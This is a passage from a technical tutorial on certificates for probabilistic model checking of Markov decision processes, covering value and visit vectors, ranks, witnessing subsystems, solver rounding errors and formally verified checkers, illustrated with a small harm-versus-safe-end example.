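- Harm has rank 0, and any other state with a finite rank has a supporting action that can lead to a state of lower rank.
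- Every state with a positive x has a finite rank.

Here is the check for x(s) = 0.06, x(f) = 0.2, with r(harm) = 0, r(f) = 1, r(s) = 2 and r(safe end) = ∞:

1. In f, "override" gives an average of 0.2, so it is supporting. It can lead to harm, which has rank 0, so rank 1 is correct.
2. In s, "fast" gives 0.3·0.2 = 0.06, so it is supporting. It can lead to f, which has rank 1, so rank 2 is correct. ("Cautious" gives only 0.01 and doesn't count.)
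3. The safe end has x = 0, so it may have rank ∞.

The false vector fails in f. With x(f) = 1, "override" gives 0.2 and "retry" gives 0.25, so neither supports the value. Only "wait" does, and it leads back to f, which can't have a lower rank than itself. The rank of f is therefore ∞ while x(f) is positive, so the checker rejects the certificate.

The proof that the conditions suffice uses a policy that always takes the supporting actions that can lower the rank. Under this policy, the expected value of x never falls from one step to the next, with harm counted as 1. From any state with a positive x, the policy has some chance of reaching harm within a fixed number of steps, so it can't stay in such states forever without harm. In the long run, all of the expected value comes from runs that have ended in harm, so the probability of harm is at least x(start). The upper-bound proof in the previous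 section uses the same argument in the other direction.

Chatterjee and colleagues also allow the certificate to name the policy, which makes the file larger. The condition on ranks is stricter for the claim that every policy causes at least a certain amount of harm. Every action in a state of finite rank must then be able to lower the rank. Because "wait" is available in f, f fails this condition whatever its value, as it should, since a policy that waits in f forever causes no harm.

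### The part of the model that accounts for the harm

When a visit vector proves that harm is too likely, an engineer next wants to know where in the model the harm arises. Harmful runs can be listed until their probabilities add up to λ, but such lists tend to be huge. A witnessing subsystem is usually more compact. It keeps some of the model's states, deletes the rest, and redirects every transition into a deleted state to the safe end. This can only remove harmful runs, so if harm still has probability λ in the subsystem, its probability in the full model is at least λ.

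States and actions whose entries in y are 0 can be removed from the model. Funke and colleagues prove that the states and actions with positive entries in y always form a witnessing subsystem, and that every witnessing subsystem contains the states and actions with positive entries in some valid y. In the running example, the entries for "cautious" and "retry" are 0, so "fast" and "override" alone account for the full 0.06. In a model with thousands of states, most entries might be 0. The subsystem on its own is a poor certificate, as a policy is, but y is a certificate that also identifies the subsystem.

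A subsystem can also show which parts of a model a safety proof needs. Funke and colleagues do this by swapping the roles of the two outcomes, so that deleted states count as harm and what remains must still end safely often enough under every policy. If the example keeps only s and treats every fault as harm, the limit is 0.3, because "fast" enters f with probability 0.3. The matching certificate is z(s) = 0.3, z(f) = 1. Errors in modelling f cannot invalidate this limit, because z(f) = 1 is already the worst case. Anyone who can accept a loose limit may therefore be able to leave large parts of a model unexamined.

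Funke and colleagues show that deciding whether a witnessing subsystem of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for Markov chains without cycles. An efficient method for finding the smallest one in every case would therefore also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient solution. They prove NP-completeness by reduction from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains k members who are all linked to each other.

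Finding three mutual friends in a network of five people amounts to finding a small subsystem of a Markov chain. The chain moves from its start state to each person with probability 1/5, and from each person to each of their friendships with probability 1/5. A friendship always leads to the target, and all remaining probability goes to the other outcome. Each link between a person and a friendship that the subsystem keeps adds 1/25 to the probability of reaching the target. Three mutual friends and their three friendships have six such links, which gives 6/25. Any other choice of six person and friendship states has at most five links. So a subsystem with six of these states reaches 6/25 if and only if it contains three mutual friends. However, there is an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a subsystem of a given size can reach a given probability if the chain is shaped like a tree.

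A mixed-integer linear program finds exact solutions, using a 0-or-1 variable for each state to record whether it stays. Funke and colleagues propose a faster heuristic that solves a series of ordinary linear programs. The first minimises the sum of the certificate's entries. The next weights each entry by 1 divided by its previous value, so tiny entries get large weights and the solver tends to push them to 0. On a model of an anonymous-browsing protocol, the first reweighting made the subsystems smaller, and further rounds changed little.

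Funke and colleagues compared the heuristic with COMICS, a tool that builds subsystems by adding likely paths one after another. On two Markov chain models, the heuristic's running time did not depend on the threshold λ, while COMICS slowed down as λ grew. On one of the models, a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states, one mode of COMICS stopped with an error and the other ran out of memory at the higher thresholds. The heuristic has two versions, one based on value vectors and one on visit vectors. A different version beat COMICS on each model, and they don't know how to predict which will do better.

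The exact method reached the 30-minute time limit on almost all Markov chain instances. Among the MDPs, it finished for only one property of the smaller model, which has 528 states. The heuristic took less than five minutes on every MDP instance, including those with 36,850 states. Its subsystems were mostly no larger than the smallest that the exact method had found when time ran out.

In the MDP results, subsystems for every-policy claims grew towards the whole model as the threshold approached the true value, whereas those for some-policy claims could stay much smaller. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two models, but it fits the logic of the claims. A tight safety proof has to account for every route to harm, while a harmful policy may need only one.

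### Several requirements at once

A system that does nothing is often safe, so a limit on harm is usually paired with a performance requirement. Suppose that, in the running example, a task counts as quick if "fast" completes it without a fault. Is there a policy that keeps the probability of harm at or below 0.025 and finishes quickly with probability at least 0.35?

None of the four policies without randomness qualifies. The two that pick "cautious" never finish quickly, and the two that pick "fast" cause harm with probability 0.035 and 0.06. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* extends the visit vector to such questions by adding one inequality per requirement. It first turns every requirement into a lower bound, so "harm at most 0.025" becomes "safe end at least 0.975". The vector y(s, cautious) = y(s, fast) = 0.545, y(f, retry) = 0.19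 satisfies the conditions on visits. It gives

- safe end: 0.95·0.545 + 0.7·0.545 + 0.4·0.19 = 0.97525
- quick finish: 0.7·0.545 = 0.3815

Both requirements hold, and the recovered policy tosses a fair coin in s and always retries in f.

Proving that no policy meets a set of requirements takes a value vector and a weight for each requirement. Suppose someone asks for harm at most 0.01 and a quick finish with probability at least 0.2. Give a safe end the weight 1 and a quick finish the additional weight 0.03. A policy that met both requirements would score at least 0.99 + 0.03·0.2 = 0.996. But the values x(s) = 0.995 and x(f) = 0.9 bound the score of every policy:

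| Action | Inequality | Check |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | x(s) ≥ 0.95 + 0.05·x(f) | 0.995 ≥ 0.995 |
| fast | x(s) ≥ 0.7·1.03 + 0.3·x(f) | 0.995 ≥ 0.991 |
| retry | x(f) ≥ 0.4 + 0.5·x(s) | 0.9 ≥ 0.8975 |
| override | x(f) ≥ 0.8 | 0.9 ≥ 0.8 |

No policy scores above 0.995, so none meets both requirements. Farkas' lemma again guarantees that suitable weights and values exist whenever the requirements are incompatible. The weights also show a rate at which the system can trade safety for speed.

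*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* also covers requirements on infinite runs, such as "the server answers every request" or "from some point on, the alarm stays off". Such a requirement is ω-regular if a finite automaton reading the infinite run can recognise it. The method combines the model with one automaton per requirement, so that the state also records the progress of each. In the long run, the combined system stays inside some end component, and the requirements that hold depend on which one and on how the policy behaves there. The method therefore merges each maximal end component into one state and adds an exit for every set of requirements that a policy can satisfy together inside it. The probability of meeting a requirement then becomes the probability of taking an exit whose set includes it. This is a reachability problem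 with several targets, so the certificates above apply.

The recipient must also check the merging, and can use ranks to do so. Each component has a root state. One set of ranks shows that every state in the component can reach the root, and another shows that the root can reach every state. A third set gives each component a single rank, and every action that can leave a component must have a chance of leading to a component of lower rank. This rules out any larger end component that the solver might have missed. Earlier work used expected rewards instead of this third set, but computing them takes a linear program or an iterative method, whereas a simple graph search finds the ranks.

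The certificates grow linearly with the combined model but exponentially with the number of requirements. The exponential growth arises partly because the recipient may need proof that no end component satisfies a certain set of requirements together. Deciding whether such a component exists is NP-complete, so short proofs that none exists are unlikely in general. Both papers test implementations on benchmark models, and the later one provides a C++ tool built on Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker.

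## Getting a valid certificate out of a solver

The vectors in the running example were calculated by hand. For a model with a hundred thousand states, a program has to find them, usually by linear programming, policy iteration or value iteration. A vector that understates the risk fails the check. A vector that is correct to sixteen decimal places can also fail, because most solvers round their numbers and the inequalities must hold exactly.

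Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, compared the methods on 80 benchmark problems, with four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes for each. They recommend value iteration as the default, especially a variant called optimistic value iteration, but found that other methods perform better on particular models. They mostly sought answers correct to within a small error. A certificate has to satisfy every inequality exactly, so the case for using the slower exact methods is stronger for certificates.

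### Linear programming

The inequalities Az ≥ b already form a linear program, so a general-purpose solver can handle them directly. In the running example, if neither entry may exceed 1, the feasible pairs (z(s), z(f)) fill a pentagon with corners at (1, 1), (1, 0.6), (0.2, 0.2), (0.06, 0.2) and (0.3, 1). The simplex method moves from corner to corner, lowering the sum of the entries each time. From (1, 1) it can go to (0.3, 1) and then to (0.06, 0.2), where it stops because both neighbouring corners have larger sums. Interior-point methods approach the same corner through the inside of the region. Their running time can be guaranteed to be polynomial in the size of the model, whereas value iteration and policy iteration take exponential time in the worst case.

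The guarantee is of little use in practice. Gurobi, the fastest of the ten linear programming solvers compared and a commercial product, solved 47 of the 80 problems correctly, while plain value iteration solved 74. Gurobi also uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits, and it accepts inequalities that fail by less than a tolerance (10⁻⁶ by default).

Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of models that shows how badly this can go wrong. The system starts between two chains of n steps, one ending in a target, which we can read as harm, and the other in a dead end. There are two actions:

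- "Move" takes the system from the start into either chain with probability 0.5 each. Inside a chain, it advances one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the start.
- "Jump" takes the system straight to one of the two ends, with probability 0.5 each.

A policy that always jumps causes harm with probability 1/2. The most harmful policy jumps only in the last state before the dead end, moves everywhere else, and causes harm with probability 2/3.

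Suppose the start state's value is 1/2 and every other value is as low as the inequalities then allow. Only the inequality for "move" at the start fails, because it requires a value of at least 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, so an exact check rejects these values for every n. For n = 19, the shortfall is about 0.00000095, just inside Gurobi's tolerance. Gurobi solves this model correctly up to n = 18 and reports about 1/2 for longer chains. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, it is correct up to n = 28. HiGHS, an open-source solver, fails at the same lengths when given the same tolerances. A vector can therefore satisfy every inequality to within a millionth and still understate the worst case by a sixth.

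Some solvers avoid rounding error by calculating with fractions. SoPlex can start in floating point and finish with exact fractions, while Z3 uses fractions throughout. SoPlex solved 10 of the 80 problems and Z3 solved 1, so exact linear programming is mainly an option for small models. It is also the natural choice for questions that are already linear programs, such as whether a policy can meet several requirements at once. A solver can return the visit vector along with the value vector.

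### Policy iteration

Policy iteration looks for the most harmful policy by repeated improvement:

1. Pick any policy without randomness and compute the probability of harm from each state of its Markov chain by solving a system of linear equations.
2. In each state, compare the available actions using those values, and switch to the action with the highest average next value if it beats the present one.
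3. If any action changed, return to step 1 with the new policy. Otherwise stop.

There are finitely many such policies and each round produces a worse one for safety, so the procedure ends. In the running example, starting from the most harmless policy, it takes two rounds:

| Policy | z(s) | z(f) | Switch in s | Switch in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious, retry | 1/195 | 4/39 | to fast, 2/65 | to override, 1/5 |
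| fast, override | 3/50 | 1/5 | none | none |

The solver's last round makes the same comparison as the certificate check. No action in any state has an average next value above the state's own value, which is the condition Φ(z) ≤ z, where Φ is the Bellman operator. If the solver used fractions throughout, the final vector is a valid certificate and also gives the exact maximum. Together with a ranking function, the vector also proves the matching lower bound.

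Exact solving can be slow because the fractions grow. Even the tiny example turns probabilities such as 1/20 and 1/2 into 1/195, and in large models the numerators and denominators can become enormous. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the most efficient exact method in practice is policy iteration with an exact LU decomposition, which splits the system of equations into two triangular systems that can be solved one unknown at a time.

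Two additions make it much faster. The first is to split the model into groups of states that can all reach each other and solve the groups in order, starting with those at the end of the process. With this change, Hartmanns and colleagues could solve 50 of 80 problems exactly, up from 27. The second is to take the starting policy from a quick floating-point run. The exact rounds correct any errors in that policy, and if it is good, there may be only one round to do.

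Running policy iteration itself in floating point is risky because a small error in step 1 can make step 2 miss an improvement. Hartmanns and colleagues prove this with an example. In the start state, action a leads to a state from which harm follows with probability 0.1. Action b leads to a state that returns to the start with probability 1 − δ and otherwise ends in harm or safety with equal probability. Choosing b every time therefore causes harm with probability 0.5.

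Suppose δ is 10⁻⁶ and the equation solver is accurate to within 10⁻⁶. Under the policy that picks a, the true value after b is 0.1000004, so the algorithm should switch. But the solver may return 0.100001 for the state after a, which is within its permitted error. Then a looks better, so the algorithm stops and reports about 0.1 when the maximum is 0.5. On the 80 problems, several of the inexact equation solvers each led to 3 to 10 wrong results.

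Policy iteration performs best, and value iteration worst, on models that repeatedly return the system to its starting state. Hartmanns and colleagues tested solvers on 200 such models from a runtime monitoring application. Value iteration did clearly worse than policy iteration or linear programming, and many of its answers were wrong.

### Interval iteration

Value iteration starts with 0 in every state except harm and applies Φ repeatedly. The values rise towards the maximal probabilities of harm but usually reach them only in the limit, so until then they are too low to serve as upper bounds. For years, tools stopped when the values had almost stopped changing, and the result could be arbitrarily wrong. On the model with two chains and n = 20, this stopping rule gives 0.500.

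Interval iteration adds a second sequence that starts with 1 in every state except the safe ends and comes down. In the running example the two sequences meet after four rounds:

| Round | Lower z(s) | Lower z(f) | Upper z(s) | Upper z(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

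In exact arithmetic, every upper vector in the table is a valid certificate, because the first one is valid and applying Φ to a certificate gives another. Someone who only needs to prove a limit of 0.1 can stop after round 3. In most models the sequences never meet exactly, so the solver stops when the gap between them is small enough, typically 10⁻⁶.

End components can cause the upper sequence to get stuck at a fixed point that is too high, so the solver first merges each one into a single state. After the iteration, it can give every state in the component the merged state's value. Both sides of the inequality are then equal for any action that stays inside the component, so the vector also satisfies the inequality in the original model.

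Each round needs only one pass over the transitions, so these methods handle large models well. In the model checker Storm, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 of the 80 problems, with no wrong results. Optimistic value iteration first raises its values from below until they settle, then guesses an upper vector slightly above them and tests it. The test uses the same condition as a certificate, Φ(z) ≤ z, so the method should be easy to adapt. Chatterjee and colleagues leave that for later work and produce their certificates with ordinary interval iteration.

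### How rounding breaks a certificate

Most computers store a number in double precision, which has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Neither 0.06 nor 0.2 has a finite binary expansion, so both have to be rounded. The nearest double to 0.06 is about 0.0599999999999999978, which is slightly low, and the nearest to 0.2 is about 0.2000000000000000111, which is slightly high.

Suppose a solver returns the right answer for the running example, z(s) = 0.06 and z(f) = 0.2, as doubles. The inequality for "override" holds because the stored z(f) is above 0.2. But "fast" requires z(s) to be at least 0.3·z(f), and the stored z(s) is too low by about 2.2·10⁻¹⁸ even if z(f) is exactly 0.2, and by about 5.6·10⁻¹⁸ with the stored z(f). An exact check therefore rejects the certificate. A check in double precision would accept it, because the product of 0.3 and 0.2 rounds to the same double as 0.06.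 A checker that accepts small violations would also accept those in the model with two chains, even though accepting this one may seem more sensible than rejecting it.

Raising z(s) to 0.0600001 repairs the certificate. The inequality for "fast" then holds with slack, and the one for "retry" requires z(f) to be at least 0.13000005, which it is. The new vector proves a limit of 0.0600001 instead of 0.06. Proving exactly 0.06 requires submitting the fractions 3/50 and 1/5.

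Large models are harder to patch this way, because raising one entry can break another state's inequality. Adding the same small amount to every entry doesn't always work either. If an action leads only to non-absorbing states, both sides of its inequality rise equally, so any violation stays the same size.

### Safe rounding and smoothing

Chatterjee and colleagues change the iteration so that its vectors are more likely to pass. Processors round each result to the nearest double by default, but they can also be set to round up or down. The first remedy, safe rounding, uses this setting to always round results up in the upper sequence and down in the lower sequence. In the running example, the product of 0.3 and 0.2 becomes the next double above 0.06, about 0.0600000000000000047, and the inequality for "fast" holds.

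Safe rounding can slow the iteration down or keep the two sequences from getting close enough. It also acts only on the results of calculations, so it doesn't correct errors in the inputs. In their implementation, Storm converts the model's transition probabilities to the nearest doubles before the iteration starts, and those may be too low. For example, if a state's only action leads to harm with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a safe end, Storm stores the 0.3 as a double that is slightly lower. The iteration copies that double into the value vector without rounding, and the exact check fails.

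Smoothing deals with this case too. It replaces Φ by a mixture of the old vector and the new one,

Φᵧ(x) = γ·x + (1 − γ)·Φ(x), with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

Iterating Φᵧ with γ = 0 is ordinary value iteration. For every permitted γ, Φᵧ(x) − x = (1 − γ)·(Φ(x) − x), and 1 − γ is positive. Φᵧ therefore has the same fixed points as Φ, and Φᵧ(x) ≤ x holds exactly when Φ(x) ≤ x does, so a certificate for the smoothed operator is also a certificate for the original.

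The benefit is that the upper sequence keeps some distance from the values it has to exceed. From the valid certificate z(s) = 0.1, z(f) = 0.25, one ordinary step gives 0.075 and 0.2. The entry for f now equals the minimum that "override" requires, so even a tiny rounding error in the wrong direction would invalidate the certificate. One step with γ = 0.9 instead gives 0.0975 and 0.245, and the entry for f exceeds its minimum by 0.045. That margin shrinks by a tenth at each step. When it reaches 10⁻⁷, the bound is tight enough for almost any purpose, and the margin is still billions of times larger than the rounding errors of a single step.

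Smoothing slows the solver. Bringing the margin for f below 10⁻⁷ takes 125 steps with γ = 0.9, 5 steps with γ = 0.05, and one step without smoothing. A small γ gives less protection at each step, which is a reason to combine it with safe rounding.

### How often a valid certificate comes out

Chatterjee and colleagues tested exact policy iteration and seven versions of interval iteration on 447 problems about reachability or expected rewards. Most come from a standard benchmark collection. The rest were added because that collection has no models with nontrivial end components. (The paper gives 366 and 71 problems for the two groups, a total of 437, but the results for each method add up to 447.) Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 900 seconds to produce upper and lower bounds within a relative distance of 10⁻⁶ of each other in every state. Storm then checked the bounds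 in exact arithmetic.

| Method | Valid | Invalid | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, default rounding | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| with safe rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| with smoothing, γ = 0.8 | 303 | 77 | 67 |
| with smoothing, γ = 0.9 | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| with smoothing, γ = 0.95 | 335 | 33 | 79 |
| with both, γ = 0.05 | 338 | 44 | 65 |
| with both, γ = 0.8 | 342 | 38 | 67 |

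Ordinary interval iteration produced an invalid certificate for half of the problems. Chatterjee and colleagues think rounding is the likely cause, so many of the invalid vectors may have been numerically very accurate. Smoothing alone helped more than safe rounding alone, but it matched the combination of the two only when γ was close to 1. When the two were combined, the choice of γ hardly mattered. Chatterjee and colleagues consider the combination with γ = 0.05 the best version of interval iteration overall, although γ = 0.8 produced four more valid certificates. Even the best versions produced more than 30 invalid certificates.

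Despite its poor reputation, exact policy iteration never produced an invalid certificate, and it solved more problems than any version of interval iteration. But the two methods fail on different models, so exact policy iteration and interval iteration with γ = 0.05 together certified 396 of the 447 problems, 45 more than exact policy iteration alone. A developer can run both and deliver whichever certificate passes.

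With exact policy iteration, generating a certificate typically took at most twice as long as solving the problem without one, and often much less. With interval iteration and both remedies, it typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long, partly because smoothing slows convergence. The check also exposed bugs in the new code during development. The accompanying *Artifact* (2025) contains the modified version of Storm, the benchmark files and the original logs, so others can repeat the experiment.

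The number of states is the harder limit. Generation usually finished within a minute for up to about 100,000 states, but usually ran out of time above 10 million. Seven measured quantities with ten possible values each give 10 million states.

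## Checking a certificate without trusting the solver

A solver for large models is a complicated program, and Chatterjee and colleagues name four sources of error: programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in third-party software such as commercial linear programming solvers. Testing can miss such errors for a long time. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode for one improved version of value iteration omits a detail that matters on only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. Someone who checks the value vector z doesn't need to know about these errors, because a vector that understates the risk fails the check whatever went wrong in the solver.

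### The checking procedure

The checker receives the model, the list of unsafe states, the start state, z and the claimed limit λ. It uses exact fractions in every calculation.

1. Read the model. Reject it if some state has no action, if a probability is negative, or if the probabilities of an action don't add up to exactly 1.
2. Read z. Reject it if a state has no entry or if an entry lies outside the range from 0 to 1.
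3. For every state q that is not unsafe and every action a available in q, add up P(q, a, t)·z(t) over all next states t, counting z(t) as 1 if t is unsafe. Reject z if the sum is greater than z(q).
4. Accept if the start state's entry is at most λ, and otherwise reject.

In the running example, with z(s) = 3/50 and z(f) = 1/5, the sum for "retry" is 1/2·3/50 + 1/10·1 + 2/5·0 = 13/100, which is below 1/5. The checker doesn't need a list of safe ends, because the only action at a safe end leads back to it, so the value 0 passes there, and any vector that gives 0 to a state from which harm is possible fails the check.

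Leaving out the test in step 1 would be dangerous because a typing error could make a false limit pass. Suppose someone enters the probability of harm after "override" as 0.02 instead of 0.2 and leaves the probability of the safe end at 0.8. Safe outcomes add nothing to the sums in step 3, so the missing 0.18 would count as safe. The vector z(s) = 0.036, z(f) = 0.12 would then pass and appear to prove a limit of 0.036, when the true maximum is 0.06.

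Step 3 takes one multiplication and one addition per transition, and one comparison per state-action pair. The example has nine transitions out of s and f. The checker goes through all the transitions once, while a solver may do so thousands of times. The checker can check the inequalities in any order or divide them among several processors, since none depends on the result of another.

This also makes exact fractions practical. An exact solver uses the results of each round in the next, so the numerators and denominators grow. Schäffeler (2025), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, observed this with a variant of value iteration that uses each new value as soon as it is available. The variant should converge faster than the ordinary version, but in exact arithmetic it performed worse because its fractions became larger. The checker computes every sum directly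 from numbers in the files, so its fractions don't grow from round to round.

Any z that satisfies the inequalities bounds the probability of harm, and the proof of this does not depend on how the solver found z. The developer can therefore replace the solver without changing the checker.

An algorithm that delivers such evidence with its result is called a certifying algorithm. Schäffeler's simplest example is sorting, which needs no extra evidence because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. He writes that programmers had used the technique for decades before LEDA, a software library of algorithms, made the name popular. Competitions for SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true, already use formally verified checkers. In model checking without probabilities, a negative answer is easy to prove because a single run that breaks the requirement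 is enough. A positive answer needs a proof that covers all runs. For MDPs, the value vector serves as that proof.

### Degrees of independence

A check is worth more if it shares less with the program that produced the certificate.

| Who checks | Errors that can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| The tool that found z | Mistakes in building the model, and in any code that the solver and the check share |
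| A separate program | Mistakes in building the model, and in the separate program |
| A program with a correctness proof | Mistakes in building, exporting or reading the model |
| A third party who also rebuilds the model and uses a proved checker | Mistakes in the description from which both parties build the model, and in reading the rebuilt model |

When Chatterjee and colleagues compared ways of generating certificates, Storm checked its own output. If Storm had parsed a model incorrectly, the solver and the check would both have used the same wrong model, so the check would not have caught the error.

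To rule this out, a third party can use a different tool to rebuild the MDP from the system's original description in a modelling language such as PRISM or JANI. The two tools may number the states differently, and z is only a list of numbers, so its entries may be matched to the wrong states. A mismatch can waste time, but it can't lead to a false limit for the rebuilt model, because any vector that passes the check is a valid certificate for the model on which it passed. In the example, swapping the two entries would give z(s) = 0.2 and z(f) = 0.06, and the check would fail at "override".

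### A checker with a correctness proof

A separate checker may also have bugs, and a bug that makes it skip an inequality could lead it to accept a false limit. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore developed their checker in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. People using a proof assistant write definitions, theorems and the main steps of proofs, and the software fills in the details and checks everything down to the axioms. In Isabelle, a small kernel applies the rules of logic and rejects flawed proofs, so bugs in the rest of the software can't produce a false theorem.

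The proofs show that all the certificates in the paper are sound, including value vectors for upper limits and value vectors combined with ranks for lower limits. The proofs also cover expected rewards, which can represent costs or running times, and include the standard results that a paper would normally cite. Isabelle turned the verified checking algorithms into a Standard ML program, which calculates with exact fractions.

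The theory for checking the claim "harm has probability at most λ under every policy" already existed. Schäffeler credits an earlier Isabelle library by Hölzl with a verified checker for upper limits on maximal probabilities. Hölzl had no method for generating certificates and reported no experiments. Schäffeler's work added lower limits, rewards and a version of Storm that produces the certificates.

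The proofs don't cover what happens before the check. Storm builds the MDP from its description and writes the MDP and the certificate to files, which the checker then parses. A mistake in any of these steps can change the model. If the parser lost the last action of every state that has more than one, s would keep only "cautious" and f only "retry". The checker would then accept z(s) = 0.0052, z(f) = 0.104 and a limit less than a tenth of the true maximum, because its calculation would be correct for the altered model.

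The checker finishes within a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million. Adding it to certificate generation by exact policy iteration roughly doubled the running time, and some problems that had finished without it ran out of time or memory. Chatterjee and colleagues used it to certify reference results for the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, the standard collection for comparing tools. If a tool's result contradicts a certified result for the same model, the tool's result is wrong.

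Parsing is a major bottleneck, which Schäffeler attributes to the certificates' plain-text format. He proposes a compact binary format. *UMB* (2026) introduces a binary file format for probabilistic models that list every state, and several tools already support it. Property specifications are a possible future extension, so for now the claim has to be sent separately from the model. A faster format would not reduce what the recipient has to trust, because an unverified program would still have to read it. Schäffeler lists verified parsers and a formal definition of the modelling languages as future work.

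### Proving the solver correct instead

If a solver were proven to return correct bounds, nobody would need to check its individual results. Kohlen and colleagues built such a solver using interval iteration, which approaches the maximal probabilities from above and below. They first proved in Isabelle that the method gives correct bounds when it calculates with real numbers. They then turned it step by step into a program in LLVM, a low-level language that many compilers use internally, proving at each step that the program still meets the original specification.

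The difficult step was moving from real numbers to double precision. Kohlen and colleagues use safe rounding and prove that it keeps every sum and product on the correct side of the exact result, so nobody has to estimate the rounding error. The method needs nonnegative numbers because multiplying negative bounds can give an invalid bound. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2)·(−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1·1. Probabilities are never negative, so the method applies here.

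The final theorem guarantees that the true probability for every state lies between the two results, however many rounds the program has run. It doesn't guarantee that the results get close. The sequences provably converge to the same values in real arithmetic, but rounding could keep them apart.

In tests on 49 benchmark problems with one million to 100 million states, the bounds always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The verified program took about as long as two unverified versions of the same method, and every problem took less than ten minutes. These times don't include building the model or merging its end components.

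The program runs inside an existing model checker called mcsta, and the theorem assumes that mcsta passes it a well-formed model. According to Kohlen and colleagues, mcsta already contains a verified program for finding end components, about as fast as the code it replaced. The step that then merges these components still lacks a verified implementation, as does the code that connects the verified program to mcsta. Mcsta stores each probability as a fraction of two 64-bit integers. The connecting code converts both integers to doubles and divides them twice, rounding down once and up once. Converting a large integer to a double can also involve rounding, and no proof covers that conversion.

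### Mixing verified and unverified parts

Other projects verify most of an algorithm and check the rest. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) covers problems where an agent collects rewards and each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a factor γ below 1. An unverified solver finds approximate values, then a verified program runs a final round of value iteration in exact arithmetic.

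If one round changes no value by more than d, the discount factor γ ensures that the values before that round were within d/(1 − γ) of the correct ones. Reachability probabilities are not discounted, so a small change in the last round does not bound the error. The certificate check therefore uses the direction of the change, and accepts z only if another round would raise none of its entries.

*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024), by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, handles models with too many states to list. Each state assigns values to several variables, and each part of the model depends on only a few of those variables, so the algorithm never has to go through the states one at a time. It does have to solve linear programs. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified everything except the linear programming solver, and wrote a verified checker for the solver's answers.

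The solver, either SoPlex or QSopt_ex, uses exact arithmetic and returns a solution to the linear program and a solution to its dual. The checker tests whether each solution satisfies its constraints and whether both give the same objective value, as in the small linear program whose minimum is 10.

This approach reached models with up to 10¹² states, compared with about 10⁵ for Schäffeler's verified programs that list every state and use exact arithmetic. But it computes discounted rewards, which are unsuitable for bounding the probability of harm. If harm counts as a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, harm after a hundred steps adds only 0.37 times its probability to the total. A bound on the discounted total could therefore be far below the true risk. The checker for linear programs isn't specific to MDPs, so it doesn't have this restriction and could be used on the linear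 program for z.

### Speed, coverage and the trusted base

Verified interval iteration handled up to 100 million states in less than ten minutes, whereas the certificate checker can take half a minute for one million. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different computers and the times for interval iteration exclude reading files. But it shows that checking can be slower than solving in practice, even though it takes far fewer operations. The checker has to parse text and calculate with fractions, while the solver uses doubles and starts with the model in memory.

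Unlike the verified solver, the certificate checker handles expected rewards as well as reachability, and it accepts results from any solver, including future ones. A verified solver needs new proofs whenever someone improves its algorithm, and Kohlen and colleagues name avoiding this work as an advantage of certificates. But they expected that, in the scheme they considered, the recipient would need separate evidence that the model has no troublesome end components. Upper limits on harm don't need this evidence, because any vector between 0 and 1 that passes the check is at or above the true maximum in every finite MDP.

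The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the result to mean what it says. The two approaches compare as follows:

| Component | Accepted certificate | Verified interval iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | no trust needed | proved |
| Checker | proved | not used |
| Merging of end components | no trust needed | trusted |
| Conversion of probabilities to doubles | not used | trusted |
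| Building and reading the model | trusted | trusted |
| Isabelle's kernel, code generation, compiler, processor | trusted | trusted |

People also have to trust that the formal definitions capture the intended concepts. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but it can't confirm that the definition describes an MDP. The definitions are short enough to read. The MDP definition in Hölzl's library, as Schäffeler prints it, takes four lines and gives each state a nonempty set of probability distributions over the next state.

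When one party develops a policy and another must approve it, a certificate is better evidence than bounds from a verified implementation. An assessor can check the certificate without access to the developer's solver, and can do so again years later with a different checker. An assessor who receives only the two bounds must either repeat the calculation or trust that it took place as described. Schäffeler considers the guarantees of a verified implementation stronger, and such a program does always return correct bounds, while a solver may fail to produce a certificate that passes.

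### What an accepted certificate leaves open

The checker proves a bound on the probability of harm only for the model, unsafe states and start state it is given. Any of these may be wrong, and the deployed system may not behave like the model. Each of these errors needs a different test.

- The model file may be wrong. If the export lost the action "fast", the vector z(s) = 0.01, z(f) = 0.2 would pass and prove a limit of 0.01. Rebuilding the model with another tool and comparing the states, actions and probabilities would expose the loss. A cryptographic hash of the file, which changes whenever the file does, shows whether the certificate belongs to the current version.
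- The unsafe set may be wrong. If someone misspells the label for harm and no state carries it, a vector of zeros passes for any model. A simple test is to ask for a visit vector that proves some positive probability of harm. If a model of a dangerous task has none, the set is probably empty. This test won't reveal a set that omits only some kinds of harm. For that, engineers can replay known accidents in the model and see whether each one ends in an unsafe state.
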